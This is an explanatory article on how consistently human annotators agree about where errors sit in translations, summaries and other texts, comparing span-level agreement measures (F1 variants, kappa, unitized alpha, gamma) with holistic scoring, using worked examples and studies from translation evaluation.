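# How reliably people agree on where an error sits in a long text

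## Marking an error and judging a whole text

People who check a text, called annotators, can grade it as a whole or mark the places where it goes wrong. Researchers collect both kinds of report on machine translations, automatic summaries, student essays and step-by-step reasoning, usually from several annotators who work independently. Inter-annotator agreement is how closely their reports match. Two annotators can agree closely on a text's grade but not on where its errors are, or the reverse.

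The difference between marking an error and judging a whole text matters to people who train, test or monitor AI systems, because much of that work relies on human judgments of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, developers adjust a model toward outputs that people rate highly. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, point out that annotators on open-ended tasks typically give a single overall score or a ranking, which reveals little about how they decided. A low score on a thousand-word answer indicates a problem, but the developer still has to find the faulty sentence. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, argue on similar grounds that marks tied to particular words are easier to explain and act on than numerical ratings. That advantage shrinks if the location of a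 mark depends mostly on who made it.

### Three tasks on one passage

In an invented example, annotators read this passage from a local history leaflet and have no other information about the bridge: "The bridge opened in 1932 and closed a decade later, in 1952. It carried a single lane of traffic. A ferry has run in its place ever since."

In a holistic judgment, each annotator gives one score or label to the whole passage. Suppose one gives it 80 out of 100 and another gives it 75. The scores are close, but they don't show whether the annotators reacted to the same thing. One may have objected to the dates and the other to the prose.

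In a fixed-unit judgment, someone divides the text beforehand into sentences, claims or steps, and annotators mark each unit right or wrong. If the units are sentences, both annotators would probably reject the first and accept the other two, which is perfect agreement. If the units are claims, the first sentence contains three: the bridge opened in 1932, it closed in 1952, and it closed ten years after opening. Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot, so annotators who agreed about the sentence may now reject different claims. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, describe a looser version of the task, in which Wiseman and colleagues showed people single sentences from computer-written sports reports and asked them to count how many facts the game data supported and how many it contradicted.

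In free span marking, annotators decide where each marked stretch of text, or span, begins and ends, without a list of places to choose from. They may mark any number of spans, including none. Kasner and colleagues define each annotation as a start position, an end position, a category and, optionally, a reason.

The bridge sentence is difficult for free span marking because annotators can defensibly mark the error in three different places. One annotator marks "1932", because the sentence would be consistent if the bridge had opened in 1942. Another marks "a decade", which should perhaps read "two decades". A third marks "1952", since a bridge that opened in 1932 and closed a decade later closed in 1942. All three annotators count one error, but their marks do not overlap.

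If an archive record gave 1932 and 1952 as the true dates, "a decade" would be the mistake. But knowing all the facts does not always show which words are wrong. Thomson and Reiter had three crowd workers mark the factual errors in 21 computer-written basketball reports, and they discuss the sentence "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points". An editor could correct it by replacing the Heat with the 76ers, Embiid's team, or by replacing Embiid with Josh Richardson. An annotator with the complete statistics could therefore mark either name, and in such cases Thomson and Reiter recorded the one the majority had marked.

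Some ways of correcting a sentence take more changes than others. In another of their examples, a sentence credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds. Williams had 14 and 1, while Solomon Hill had 30 and 6. Annotators could mark both numbers or just the name, and Thomson and Reiter told them to choose the option with the fewest errors. This rule should help annotators agree, but it doesn't show that the software got the name wrong and the numbers right.

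### How two annotators can differ

Disagreement can begin with whether the text contains an error at all. Thomson and Reiter's annotators disagreed about whether a sentence on the Bucks' frontcourt was false, because some basketball followers take "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. The researchers tried adding a glossary but dropped it, partly because an annotator who already had a meaning in mind might never look the word up.

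Annotators who agree that something is wrong may still disagree on how many errors there are. One report said that a player led "the bench" (the substitutes), when he had started the game and played badly. Some annotators marked one error, while others marked two because he was neither a leader nor a substitute. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from translation, a German sentence in which the wrong verb led to the wrong auxiliary and the annotator marked this single mistake in two places.

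Two people can also mark the same number of errors but find different ones, and much of this is oversight. In the basketball study, the largest source of disagreement was a worker leaving unmarked something that the other two had marked. Thomson and Reiter inspected these cases and concluded that most were real errors that the worker had missed. When two annotators each overlook a mistake that the other marks, the result can look just like the bridge sentence, where both saw the same mistake but marked it in different places. A program that compares only positions cannot distinguish the two cases.

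A milder form of disagreement is over boundaries, where two annotators mark the same error but start or stop at different points. One might highlight "Boston Celtics" while the other includes "the". *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, by Lommel, Popović and Burchardt, describes a Spanish translation that had "había sido" (had been) where it needed "había ido" (had gone). One professional translator marked only "sido", the word that had to change, and another marked both words. The instructions called for the shortest span containing the problem, so the first translator followed them, but Lommel and colleagues suggest that the second may have perceived the verb phrase as a single unit. Kocmi and colleagues' guidelines instead let annotators mark the rough area of the error, which makes some boundary disagreement inevitable.

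Annotators who mark the same words can still disagree about what kind of error it is and how serious it is. The same Spanish text used "Es" (is) for "You're". Lommel and colleagues found that an annotator could reasonably call this a mistranslation, a missing pronoun or a subject-verb agreement error, depending on which correct Spanish sentence the annotator had in mind. A closing date that is wrong by ten years might be a minor error in a tourist leaflet but a major one in an engineer's inspection history.

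Changing which differences are counted can reverse the result. Lommel and colleagues compared three translators' marks on that Spanish sentence. When they compared only the kinds of error each translator reported, the second and third agreed perfectly, at 1.0, and the first agreed with each of them at 0.67. When they compared the marks word by word and corrected for chance, the second and third became the worst-matched pair, at 0.53, while the first and third reached 0.89. More recent work therefore reports several figures. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, give separate scores for spans that touch at all, shared characters, matching category, matching severity and passages that both annotators leave unmarked.

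### Direct scoring, MQM and ESA

Translation research has the most settled procedures for collecting both kinds of judgment, largely because of WMT, an annual conference where organizers compare translation systems. Annotators score segments, each of which is a sentence or a paragraph.

In direct scoring, which translation researchers call Direct Assessment, annotators give each translation one overall score on a slider from 0 to 100. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested a similar slider on judgments of fluency. They suspected that five-point scales cause inconsistency by forcing people to choose between two categories when neither fits. WMT has used 0–100 scoring since 2016. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, compared annotators who had scored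 the same translations and found that they used the range very differently. WMT's organizers have tried to correct for this by standardizing the scores. They subtract the mean of an annotator's scores (or of one batch of them) from each score and divide by the standard deviation, so that a harsh annotator does not lower the results of the systems he or she happens to see.

MQM, or Multidimensional Quality Metrics, works from the errors upward. In the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set out for translation research, professional translators highlight each error, assign it a category such as accuracy or fluency, and rate its severity. They give no overall score. A formula produces one from their marks:

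penalty = 5 × (number of major errors) + 1 × (number of minor errors)

A perfect segment scores 0, and higher scores are worse. A minor punctuation error adds only 0.1. If a segment is too garbled for anyone to pick out separate errors, annotators mark all of it as a single error and it scores 25, so marking the span amounts to judging the whole segment. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment and choose the most severe if there are more.

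Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5, which best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. A later study by Kocmi and colleagues makes that choice look less arbitrary. Its annotators both marked errors and gave overall scores, and the marks best fitted the scores when a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one.

The argument for MQM is that anyone who scores a translation has already implicitly identified its faults, so it is better to have them written down. But the formula uses only the number and severity of the marks and ignores their position. In the bridge sentence, an annotator who marks "1932" as a major error and one who marks "a decade" both produce a penalty of 5, although their marks do not overlap. An annotator who marks "a decade" and "1952" as two major errors produces a penalty of 10 for the same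 mistake.

In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark spans as minor or major errors, without categories, and then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still in view. Kocmi and colleagues rely on that score rather than one calculated from the marks, because a calculated penalty grows with the length of the text. Repeating a translation with two major errors raises the penalty from 10 to 20, although the quality has not changed. In a newer variant, *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), annotators see several translations of the same document side by side.

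Omissions are awkward to mark in any of these schemes because the missing words have no position in the translation. ESA annotators mark a placeholder at the end of the segment. The MQM guidelines in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) allow annotators to highlight the untranslated words in the source text.

### Reliability and validity

High agreement shows that annotators are consistent, but they may still be wrong. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, defines reliability as the consistency of an instrument and validity as correctness relative to a desired standard. He compares two thermometers. Repeated readings vary by 0.1°C on the mercury thermometer and by 0.4°C on the infrared one, so the mercury thermometer is more reliable. If its scale had been printed three degrees too high, it would still be more reliable, but every reading would be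 wrong.

Annotators can all make the same mistake. If a guideline told them to mark the first number in any contradiction, everyone would mark "1932" and agreement would be perfect, even if the archive confirmed that date. Something similar may have happened in a study by Castilho (2021), reported in *Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation*. According to Knowles and Lo, agreement in that study was highest when annotators scored isolated sentences in random order, lower when they saw each sentence in its document, and lowest when they scored whole documents. Castilho suggested that the high agreement might not be a good sign, because an ambiguous translation could always be correct without context, and annotators may have let errors through.

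The opposite case, where answers are right but do not match, is more contentious. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, argue that reliability is a prerequisite for demonstrating validity. This is persuasive when each item has one correct label, because annotators who give different labels cannot all be right. It applies less neatly to free span marking. If three annotators mark different spans and each mark identifies a workable repair, agreement can be low even though all three did the job properly.

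Low agreement can also mean that one annotator is better than another. Popov and colleagues collected new ESA marks on English–Russian translations that WMT's annotators had already marked under the same protocol. The new group, native Russian speakers with certified advanced English, marked 3.34 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 in the WMT data. They spent a median of almost two and a half minutes on each segment, compared with 34 seconds for the WMT annotators. Two sets of marks that differ so much in size cannot agree well, and this should not count against the more careful group. Their longer list is probably closer to the truth, although some of the extra marks may not be real errors.

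## Measuring whether two people marked the same place

To measure agreement about location, researchers need a rule for when two marks count as the same. If the boundaries must be identical, a mark on "Boston Celtics" doesn't match a mark on "the Boston Celtics". If one shared letter is enough, a mark on "Celtics" matches a mark on the whole paragraph. Researchers also have to decide how to count the words that neither annotator marked, which make up most of a long text.

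### Matching marks one by one

Researchers usually turn matches into an F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that they also use to check a program's output against correct answers. One annotator, B, stands in for the correct answers. Precision is the share of A's marks that match one of B's, and recall is the share of B's marks that match one of A's. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

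Swapping A and B swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so nobody has to assume that B is right. If each mark can match at most one other, and a match earns full credit, the formula reduces to

F1 = 2 × matched pairs / (A's marks + B's marks)

Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, compare three versions. Under exact match, two marks must start and end on the same characters. Under one-character overlap, a single shared character is enough. The third version, overlap with partial credit, also pairs marks that share a character, but gives each pair only a fraction of a point:

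precision = (sum over pairs of shared characters / length of A's mark) / number of A's marks

recall = (sum over pairs of shared characters / length of B's mark) / number of B's marks

This measure counts a long mark no more than a short one. Perrella and colleagues argue that this suits MQM and ESA, where a mark's length doesn't affect its severity. They use the pairing that gives the highest F1 when marks could be paired in several ways.

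Character F1 drops the pairing altogether and compares the two sets of highlighted characters:

character F1 = 2 × characters both marked / (characters A marked + characters B marked)

Word-level F1 is the same calculation with words. Neither measures where one mark ends and the next begins. Perrella and colleagues illustrate this with the phrase "The quick brown fox jumps". If A marks "The quick" and "fox", while B marks "The", "quick" and "fox" as three separate errors, character F1 is 0.96, since only the space after "The" differs. F1 with partial credit is 0.72, because A's "The quick" can pair with B's "The" or "quick" but not both. Someone who marked each of B's eleven highlighted letters as a separate error would get a perfect character F1, although under MQM those marks would count as eleven errors instead of B's three.

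### A worked example

In a 40-word text, A marks words 11–12 and B marks words 10–15. The table gives six measures for these marks, for the same marks in a 400-word text, and for the 400-word text after A marks one more word that B did not mark. All calculations use words instead of characters.

| Measure | 40 words | 400 words | 400 words, extra mark by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match F1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
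| Overlap F1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Partial-credit F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Word-level F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Exact match gives a score of 0 because the boundaries differ, while overlap F1 is 1 because the marks overlap. With partial credit, precision is 2/2, because all of A's mark lies inside B's, and recall is 2/6, so F1 is 0.50. Word-level F1 is also 0.50, from 2 × 2 / (2 + 6). These last two scores are always equal when each annotator makes a single mark and the marks overlap, but they differ when A's extra mark is included. The extra mark is half of A's marks, so it cuts partial-credit precision to 0.5, but it is only one of A's three highlighted words, so word-level precision falls only to 0.67.

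Raw agreement is the share of words that the annotators treated alike. In the short text they differ on four words (10, 13, 14 and 15) and agree on the other 36, most of which neither marked. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A marked 5% of the words and B marked 15%. If they had chosen words independently, they would both have marked a given word 0.75% of the time and both left it unmarked 80.75% of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 0.815, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815), or 0.46.

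Raw agreement is almost useless in the long text. A's extra mark lowers it only from 0.9900 to 0.9875. If the two original marks had not overlapped, the annotators would still have differed on only eight words in 400, giving raw agreement of 0.98 and a kappa of about −0.01. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, describes the same problem with rare conditions, where agreement on the many negative results dominates the total. It recommends measuring agreement on the positive cases separately.

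### Why kappa approaches F1

The marks are the same in the longer text, but kappa rises from 0.46 to 0.50, which is also the word-level F1. Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*. They were working on medical imaging, where radiologists report the lesions they see but do not list every healthy spot.

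Let d be the number of words both annotators marked, b the number only A marked, c the number only B marked, a the number neither marked, and N the total. Kappa can then be written as

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(b + c)N + 2(ad − bc)]

Divide the top and bottom by a, and let the unmarked text grow. The term bc/a shrinks toward zero and N/a approaches 1, which leaves

2d / (b + c + 2d)

This is the word-level F1. Two people who each mark a few words in a very long text are very unlikely to mark the same word by chance, so kappa's correction for chance agreement makes little difference.

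Word-level F1 is a poor approximation of kappa when annotators mark a lot of the text. Two people who each highlighted a random half of the words would reach an F1 of about 0.5 but a kappa of about 0. Correcting for chance agreement therefore matters far more for a heavily marked student essay than for a report with two mistakes.

Carpentier and colleagues applied their formula to full-body scans of 84 children. Two radiologists reported lesions independently, and a third decided which reports referred to the same lesion. Both had found 173 of the 249 lesions, so the limiting kappa was 0.82. Leaving out the healthy sites would have given a kappa of −0.129, as though the radiologists agreed less often than chance would predict. Assuming 95 possible sites per child gave 0.815, close to the limit.

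Measured agreement also depended on the size of the unit. When Carpentier and colleagues asked only whether each child had any lesion, kappa was 0.919. With nine body regions per child it was 0.835, and with 95 regions 0.819. The radiologists' reports were the same each time, but disagreements within a larger unit aren't counted. Dividing a text into sentences instead of comparing spans should usually raise measured agreement for the same reason, though how much will depend on how the errors are spread.

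Word-level kappa treats a six-word mark as six separate decisions, when the annotator made one, and using more text doesn't fix this. Kasner and colleagues rule out kappa for free span marking because kappa needs a fixed list of units. Using words as the units makes the calculation possible, but the result measures agreement about words and can't show whether the annotators counted the same errors.

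### Unitized alpha and gamma

Klaus Krippendorff's unitized alpha and the gamma measure of Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier were built for annotators who choose their own boundaries. Both compare the disagreement in the actual marks with the disagreement that marks placed at random would produce. For alpha the formula is

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the chance level. In Krippendorff's original version from 1995, two overlapping marks contribute

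(difference between the starts)² + (difference between the ends)²

and a mark that lies wholly in text the other annotator left blank contributes its length squared. In the worked example, the starts differ by one word and the ends by three, so the pair contributes 1 + 9 = 10. A's extra one-word mark contributes 1, but an unmatched six-word mark would contribute 36. Unitized alpha therefore rewards close boundaries and penalizes long unmatched marks heavily.

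Mathet argues in *The Agreement Measure γcat* that length should not count for so much. He describes two annotators labeling the names in a text about Barack Obama. They agree on the category of "Barack Hussein Obama II" but not of "Obama". Their agreement is 50% if each name counts once and 80% if each word does, although both names refer to the same man. The argument applies just as well to errors, since a wrong digit can do more harm than a clumsy sentence.

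Gamma first decides which of A's marks corresponds to which of B's. It gives every possible pair a cost based on how far apart the marks are and whether their categories differ, sets a further cost for leaving a mark unmatched, and then looks for the cheapest overall alignment. In its usual form, the cost for position is

[(difference between the starts + difference between the ends) / (length of A's mark + length of B's mark)]²

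An unmatched mark costs 1. For the worked example the positional cost is (4/8)², or 0.25, so gamma pairs the marks. The average cost of the best alignment is called the disorder, and the final score is

gamma = 1 − observed disorder / expected disorder

where the expected disorder comes from repeatedly shuffling the annotations.

Gamma can give some credit to marks that are close together but don't touch, which is partly why Kasner and colleagues report it alongside F1. Two single-word marks on neighboring words incur a penalty of 1 as a pair and 2 if left separate, so gamma pairs them. But it gives no credit for the marks in the leaflet example's bridge sentence, even though the annotators saw the same contradiction. The marks on "a decade" and "1952" are far apart for their length, and pairing them would incur a penalty of more than 5, so gamma leaves them unmatched.

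### Texts that someone left blank

Many texts contain no errors, or none that a given annotator noticed, and the measures treat these texts very differently.

| Measure | Both left the text blank | Only one left it blank |
|---|---|---|
| F1, all versions | 1 by convention | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 1 | Share of words the other left unmarked |
| Cohen's kappa | Undefined | 0 |
| Unitized alpha | Undefined | Around 0 |
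| Gamma | Undefined | Undefined |

Perrella and colleagues use this convention for F1. It is harsh on small differences, because when one annotator marks nothing, the score is 0 whether the other made one minor mark or twelve major ones. Kasner and colleagues leave texts that an annotator didn't mark out of gamma and score them separately as 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of marks the other annotator made. One mark against none scores 0.5, and four against none score 0.2.

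Texts that neither annotator marked also matter when researchers combine results. Macro-averaging calculates F1 for each text and takes the mean. Micro-averaging pools the marks from all the texts and calculates F1 once, so a text with no marks adds nothing.

Suppose B finds no errors in seven short texts and one error in each of three others. An annotator who marks nothing gets a macro-averaged F1 of 0.7, because the seven texts that both people left blank score 1 each, and a micro-averaged F1 of 0. A second annotator marks all three errors exactly as B did but also makes one unmatched mark in four of the other texts, and gets 0.6 on both measures. Macro-averaging therefore ranks the annotator who marked nothing above the one who found all three errors.

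Perrella and colleagues showed that this happens with real data. In the MQM test sets from 2022 to 2024, between 19% and 77% of the translations had no marked errors. The researchers randomly deleted some of the marks made by four language models. Micro-averaged scores fell as more marks disappeared, as they should, but macro-averaged scores rose. Deleting the mark from every translation where a model had made only one raised the macro-averaged scores further.

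They also stretched each mark by adding characters to both ends. Exact-match F1 dropped almost to zero after a small change, and partial-credit F1 fell gradually. Overlap F1 went up, because longer marks are more likely to overlap another annotator's mark. In a 40-word text, for example, a two-word mark placed at random has about an 18% chance of overlapping another annotator's six-word mark and a 54% chance of overlapping a 20-word mark.

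These choices can change how systems rank. Perrella and colleagues ranked 13 automatic error finders on MQM data from WMT 2025. The language model Qwen3 235b came first on micro-averaged overlap F1, fifth on micro-averaged exact match and twelfth when they macro-averaged either measure. AutoLQA41 came last on all three micro-averaged measures and first on all three macro-averaged ones. Its micro-averaged recall with partial credit was about 0.06, so its first places came largely from marking no errors in texts.

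Perrella and colleagues recommend partial credit with micro-averaging. This is a sensible default when each mark stands for one error, but it still combines two kinds of disagreement in one score. A score of 0.4 could come from annotators who found the same errors but marked their boundaries differently, or from annotators who found mostly different errors but marked the shared ones identically. Reporting overlap F1 as well would help separate the two if the marks are similar in length.

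### How well people agree on these measures

Perrella and colleagues also used their preferred measure to compare people. They chose four sets of translations in which three people had marked each item under MQM. They used one set of marks as the reference and scored the other two against it. Each set of marks combined the work of several annotators.

For English–German translations from 2022, the two human F1 scores were 0.44 and 0.41. They were 0.37 and 0.38 for English–German from 2023, and 0.40 and 0.42 for Chinese–English. English–Chinese had the lowest scores, 0.28 and 0.30. These annotators worked under the most detailed protocol in translation research, so poor instructions probably don't fully explain the low scores. The texts were also shorter than a report or a book chapter, so there were fewer places to disagree about.

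Kasner and colleagues found similar figures on a different task. Seven of them, who had written the guidelines, independently marked errors in the same 12 computer-written texts, such as weather forecasts and phone descriptions. Their agreement averaged an F1 of 0.444 and a gamma of 0.399. The F1 gives partial credit for overlap but normally requires the error category to match, so it would probably be higher for location alone. For comparison, Kasner and colleagues cite a gamma of 0.31 among experts who marked propaganda techniques in news articles, a task with 18 categories. Perrella and colleagues point out that Kasner's team does not specify how it averaged F1 across texts, which makes the figure hard to compare with Perrella's.

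For the main part of the study, Kasner and colleagues accepted only crowdworkers who scored above 0.5 against the authors' marks on five chosen texts, and 50 of 230 candidates passed. The threshold was higher than the authors' average agreement with each other, although that was measured on a different selection of texts. Even so, when the authors reviewed 108 of the accepted workers' marks, they judged only 49 correct. Of the rest, 4 were partially correct, 31 were incorrect, 17 had the wrong category and 7 were undecidable.

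If the marks with the wrong category did point to real problems, about 65% of the sampled marks had found something, compared with the 45% judged fully correct. Only one author judged each mark, but the review suggests that much of the disagreement among these workers came from mistakes by the workers. They also missed many problems. In the language model marks that the authors reviewed and judged correct, only 51% of the marked characters overlapped with a human mark, even ignoring category.

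### Measures for overall judgments

Agreement on grades and scores needs different measures, because a small difference on a scale is better than a large one. Suppose two teachers grade four essays from 1 to 4. The first gives 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the second gives 4, 2, 3 and 1. They agree on two essays and differ by one point on the other two, but ordinary kappa is only 0.33.

Quadratic weighted kappa, which is common in essay scoring, takes account of the size of each difference:

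weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared difference observed / mean squared difference expected by chance)

The teachers differ by one grade on two essays, so the observed mean squared difference is 0.5. If every grade from the first teacher were paired with every grade from the second, the mean squared difference would be 2.5. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5/2.5, or 0.80.

Rank correlation ignores the grades themselves and compares the order in which the teachers place the essays. Spearman's version is

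rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of essays and no two are tied. Here it is also 0.80. Kendall's version, tau, looks at every pair of essays and subtracts the share that the teachers order differently from the share they order the same way. They agree on five pairs out of six, so tau is 0.67.

Pairwise ranking agreement is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, which is 0.83 here. Random ordering would give 0.5, so 0.6 is only slightly better than chance. Researchers also use pairwise agreement to check whether two sets of judgments rank translation systems in the same order. Agreeing on the order of systems is much easier than agreeing on the order of individual translations, because mistakes about single translations can cancel out over hundreds of them.

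If the second teacher were always one grade harsher, the rank correlation would be perfect, but weighted kappa would be below 1. Weighted kappa also depends on how much the essays vary in quality. If these teachers differed by the same amounts on essays of more similar quality, the expected figure might drop from 2.5 to 1, and weighted kappa would fall from 0.80 to 0.50.

### Comparing location with overall judgment

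F1 depends on boundaries and on how much people mark, while weighted kappa and correlation depend on the spread of quality. An F1 of 0.40 for location and a weighted kappa of 0.80 for grades therefore do not mean that people agree twice as well on grades. For the four essays alone, the figures ranged from 0.33 to 0.83 without any change in the grades. Even two chance-corrected measures may differ in how much a near miss counts as agreement.

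It is fairer to take the same annotators and texts and apply one kind of measure to smaller and smaller units. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) did this for the language model GPT-5.2 and professional linguists, using 225 translated test questions in nine languages. The model's F1 against the linguists was 0.95 for whether a segment contained any error. It was 0.55 for matching spans, where the overlap had to cover at least 80% of the shorter mark, and 0.48 for shared characters. The character score fell to 0.42 when marks with different severities received only half credit.

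Part of the drop from 0.95 to 0.55 may come from how common the errors were, so the drop may overstate how much easier detection is than localization. The linguists averaged six marks per segment. If they had found errors in nine segments out of ten, a program that flagged every segment would also have scored about 0.95. In the same study, chance-corrected agreement among five automatic systems was lower for whether a segment had an error (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.037) than for where the errors were (unitized alpha of 0.128). Only one person marked each language, so the study has no corresponding figures for people. A comparison across unit sizes should therefore report both F1 and a chance-corrected measure, along with the share of texts that contain an error.

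We can also compare how annotators rank on the two kinds of judgment, because this uses only the order within each measure and doesn't require a common scale. Perrella and colleagues did so for people and machines. In an earlier study by Proietti and colleagues, automatic systems consistently matched or beat human evaluators at scoring the same translations. At locating errors, one of the two human evaluators came first in every set, although Qwen3 235b almost tied on English–Chinese, and the other lost to a model only twice. The models all date from 2025, so newer ones may have closed the gap.

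Perrella and colleagues suggest that the difference arises partly because MQM scores don't depend on where the errors are, so a missed error and a false alarm of the same severity cancel out. Comparing locations counts both mistakes.

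## Error marks and overall scores in translation

Professional translators agree only modestly on where the errors in a translation are. In an early test in 2014, Lommel and colleagues had translators mark errors in 150 sentences for each of four language pairs (English–Spanish and English–German, in both directions). They chose near misses, translations that needed one to three edits, because errors are likely to overlap when there are many. Three to five translators marked each set.

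The researchers compared the error marks of every pair of translators word by word. Kappa averaged 0.30 and ranged from 0.18 to 0.36. Their benchmark was WMT's ranking tasks from 2011 to 2013, in which annotators compared whole translations of the same sentence. Average kappa for those tasks was between 0.32 and 0.40, depending on the language pair. Agreement on the error marks was lower in three of the four language pairs but slightly higher for English–Spanish, at 0.34 against 0.32.

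The difference of 0.1 between the kappas for marks and rankings is weak evidence that whole translations are easier to judge, because the two measure agreement on different tasks. The kappa for marks covers every word, and translators agree only if they choose the same type of error for the same word. The kappa for rankings covers comparisons between translations. The rankings weren't very reliable either. When WMT's annotators repeated the task, kappa between their old and new answers was at most 0.65.

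The translators disagreed over marks partly because they reported different numbers of errors. In the Spanish–English set, one translator marked 98 errors and another marked 255. Even if all 98 had matched, the two translators' F1 would have been only 2 × 98 / (98 + 255), or 0.56.

Translators disagreed about position more often for some kinds of error than for others. In the German–English set, they disagreed about whether a sentence had a word-order error in 8.9% of cases, and they reported word-order errors in different places in 24.2%. For mistranslations, they disagreed about whether a sentence contained one in 27.1% of cases and about its position in only 4.4%. The figures for position may be slightly too high, because they include cases where two translators marked unrelated errors of the same type.

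Word-order errors are hard to locate because there may be several ways to correct them. The Spanish sentence in which one translator marked "sido" and another marked "había sido" also contained the phrase "primer año estudiante de PPE", for a first-year student of PPE. Spanish allows both "estudiante de primer año de PPE" and "estudiante de PPE de primer año". Both translators marked a word-order error, but only one of them included "de PPE", perhaps because they had different corrections in mind. That can't explain why they differed on "sido" and "había sido", since both marks lead to the same correction.

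### Scores calculated from marks

People who mark different words can still give a translation similar scores. Freitag and colleagues tested whether scores calculated from MQM marks are more consistent than scores that translators give directly. They used ten translations of each WMT 2020 text, including human ones, in English–German and Chinese–English. Six professional translators marked errors under MQM, and another six scored segments from 0 to 6. Every segment got three sets of marks and three direct scores.

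Freitag and colleagues compared the two methods by sorting the MQM penalties into seven bins, one for each point on the direct scale. For English–German, average agreement between pairs of translators was 0.58 with MQM and 0.30 with direct scoring. For Chinese–English, it was 0.41 with MQM and 0.17 with direct scoring. This is the best evidence that people score more consistently when they have to list the errors first.

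The size of the advantage depends partly on the bins. One bin held segments with no penalty and the next held every penalty up to 5, so a translator who found one minor error counted as agreeing perfectly with one who found a major error. Penalties for the English–German machine translations averaged between 2 and 3 points, so a large share of segments probably fell into those two bins. Kocmi and colleagues argue that the choice of bin sizes is subjective and that binning favors methods whose scores already come in steps.

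Translators still differed in strictness when they used MQM. For English–German, the average penalty per segment ranged from 1.69 for the most lenient translator to 2.45 for the strictest. For Chinese–English, it ranged from 3.50 to 6.27.

Another way to avoid the problem of position is to check only whether annotators found the same kinds of error in a sentence. Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018), in *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, did this for English–Croatian, partly because Lommel and colleagues had found it very hard to compare spans. Two native speakers with experience of MQM marked errors in 100 sentences from each of three systems. Two of the systems used an older, phrase-based design, which assembles translations from stored phrases, and the third was neural.

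Kappa was 0.64 for whether a sentence had any error and 0.51 for which types of error it had. Both figures are well above the 0.30 in the earlier study, but much of the difference may come from measuring agreement on whole sentences, which are a larger unit. The two annotators also sometimes discussed difficult sentences, which probably raised their agreement.

Annotators agreed less on the better translations. Kappa for whether a sentence had any error was 0.80 for the basic phrase-based system, 0.67 for a more elaborate version and 0.51 for the neural system, which made the fewest errors. Klubička and colleagues suspect that the remaining errors were more open to interpretation. If they are right, agreement on error marks could fall as machine translation improves.

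### Marking the same translations twice

The study that introduced ESA included a harder test, in which annotators returned to their own work after two months. Kocmi and colleagues used English–German translations from WMT 2023, 12 by machines and one by a human. They collected two new sets of ESA marks and one of MQM marks, and compared them with WMT's existing MQM marks.

| Set of marks | Annotators | Errors per segment | Kendall's tau with WMT's MQM scores |
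|---|---|---|---|
| ESA, first group | 8 bilingual annotators | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| ESA, second group | 10 translators | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| New MQM | 10 MQM professionals | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| WMT's MQM | Separate expert group | 3.37 | – |

WMT's annotators marked more than six times as many errors as the new MQM group, although both groups used the same protocol on the same translations. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the annotators, which makes it difficult to treat either count as a property of the translations.

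When the new MQM annotators repeated the task, only 29.3% of their marks overlapped even partly with a mark from the other occasion. The figure fell to 16.9% when the severity also had to match, to 11.6% when both severity and category did, and to 8.4% with the more detailed subcategories. The table's caption refers to ESA, while the text describes MQM. The text must be right, because ESA annotators don't assign categories.

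The overlap between the new MQM group and WMT's group was 50.2%. WMT's annotators had marked so much more that a new mark was likely to touch one of theirs, so this figure is not evidence that annotators agree more with others than with themselves. The two groups had also used different interfaces and seen the translations in a different order, so the overlap reflects more than a change of annotators.

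WMT's MQM marks overlapped with 93% of the first ESA group's marks, but that group's marks overlapped with only 29% of WMT's. Most of the disagreement therefore came from errors that only WMT's annotators marked, which the ESA group either missed or didn't consider worth marking. Some of the 93% overlap will be chance, since longer lists of marks cover more text.

Annotators were more consistent about whether a segment had an error than about where it was. If an MQM annotator marked an error in a segment on one occasion, there was a 61.9% chance of a mark somewhere in that segment on the other. For major errors the chance was 82.1%. The ESA annotators' figures were 69.6% and 82.6%. The study doesn't report how often annotators put their major marks in the same place.

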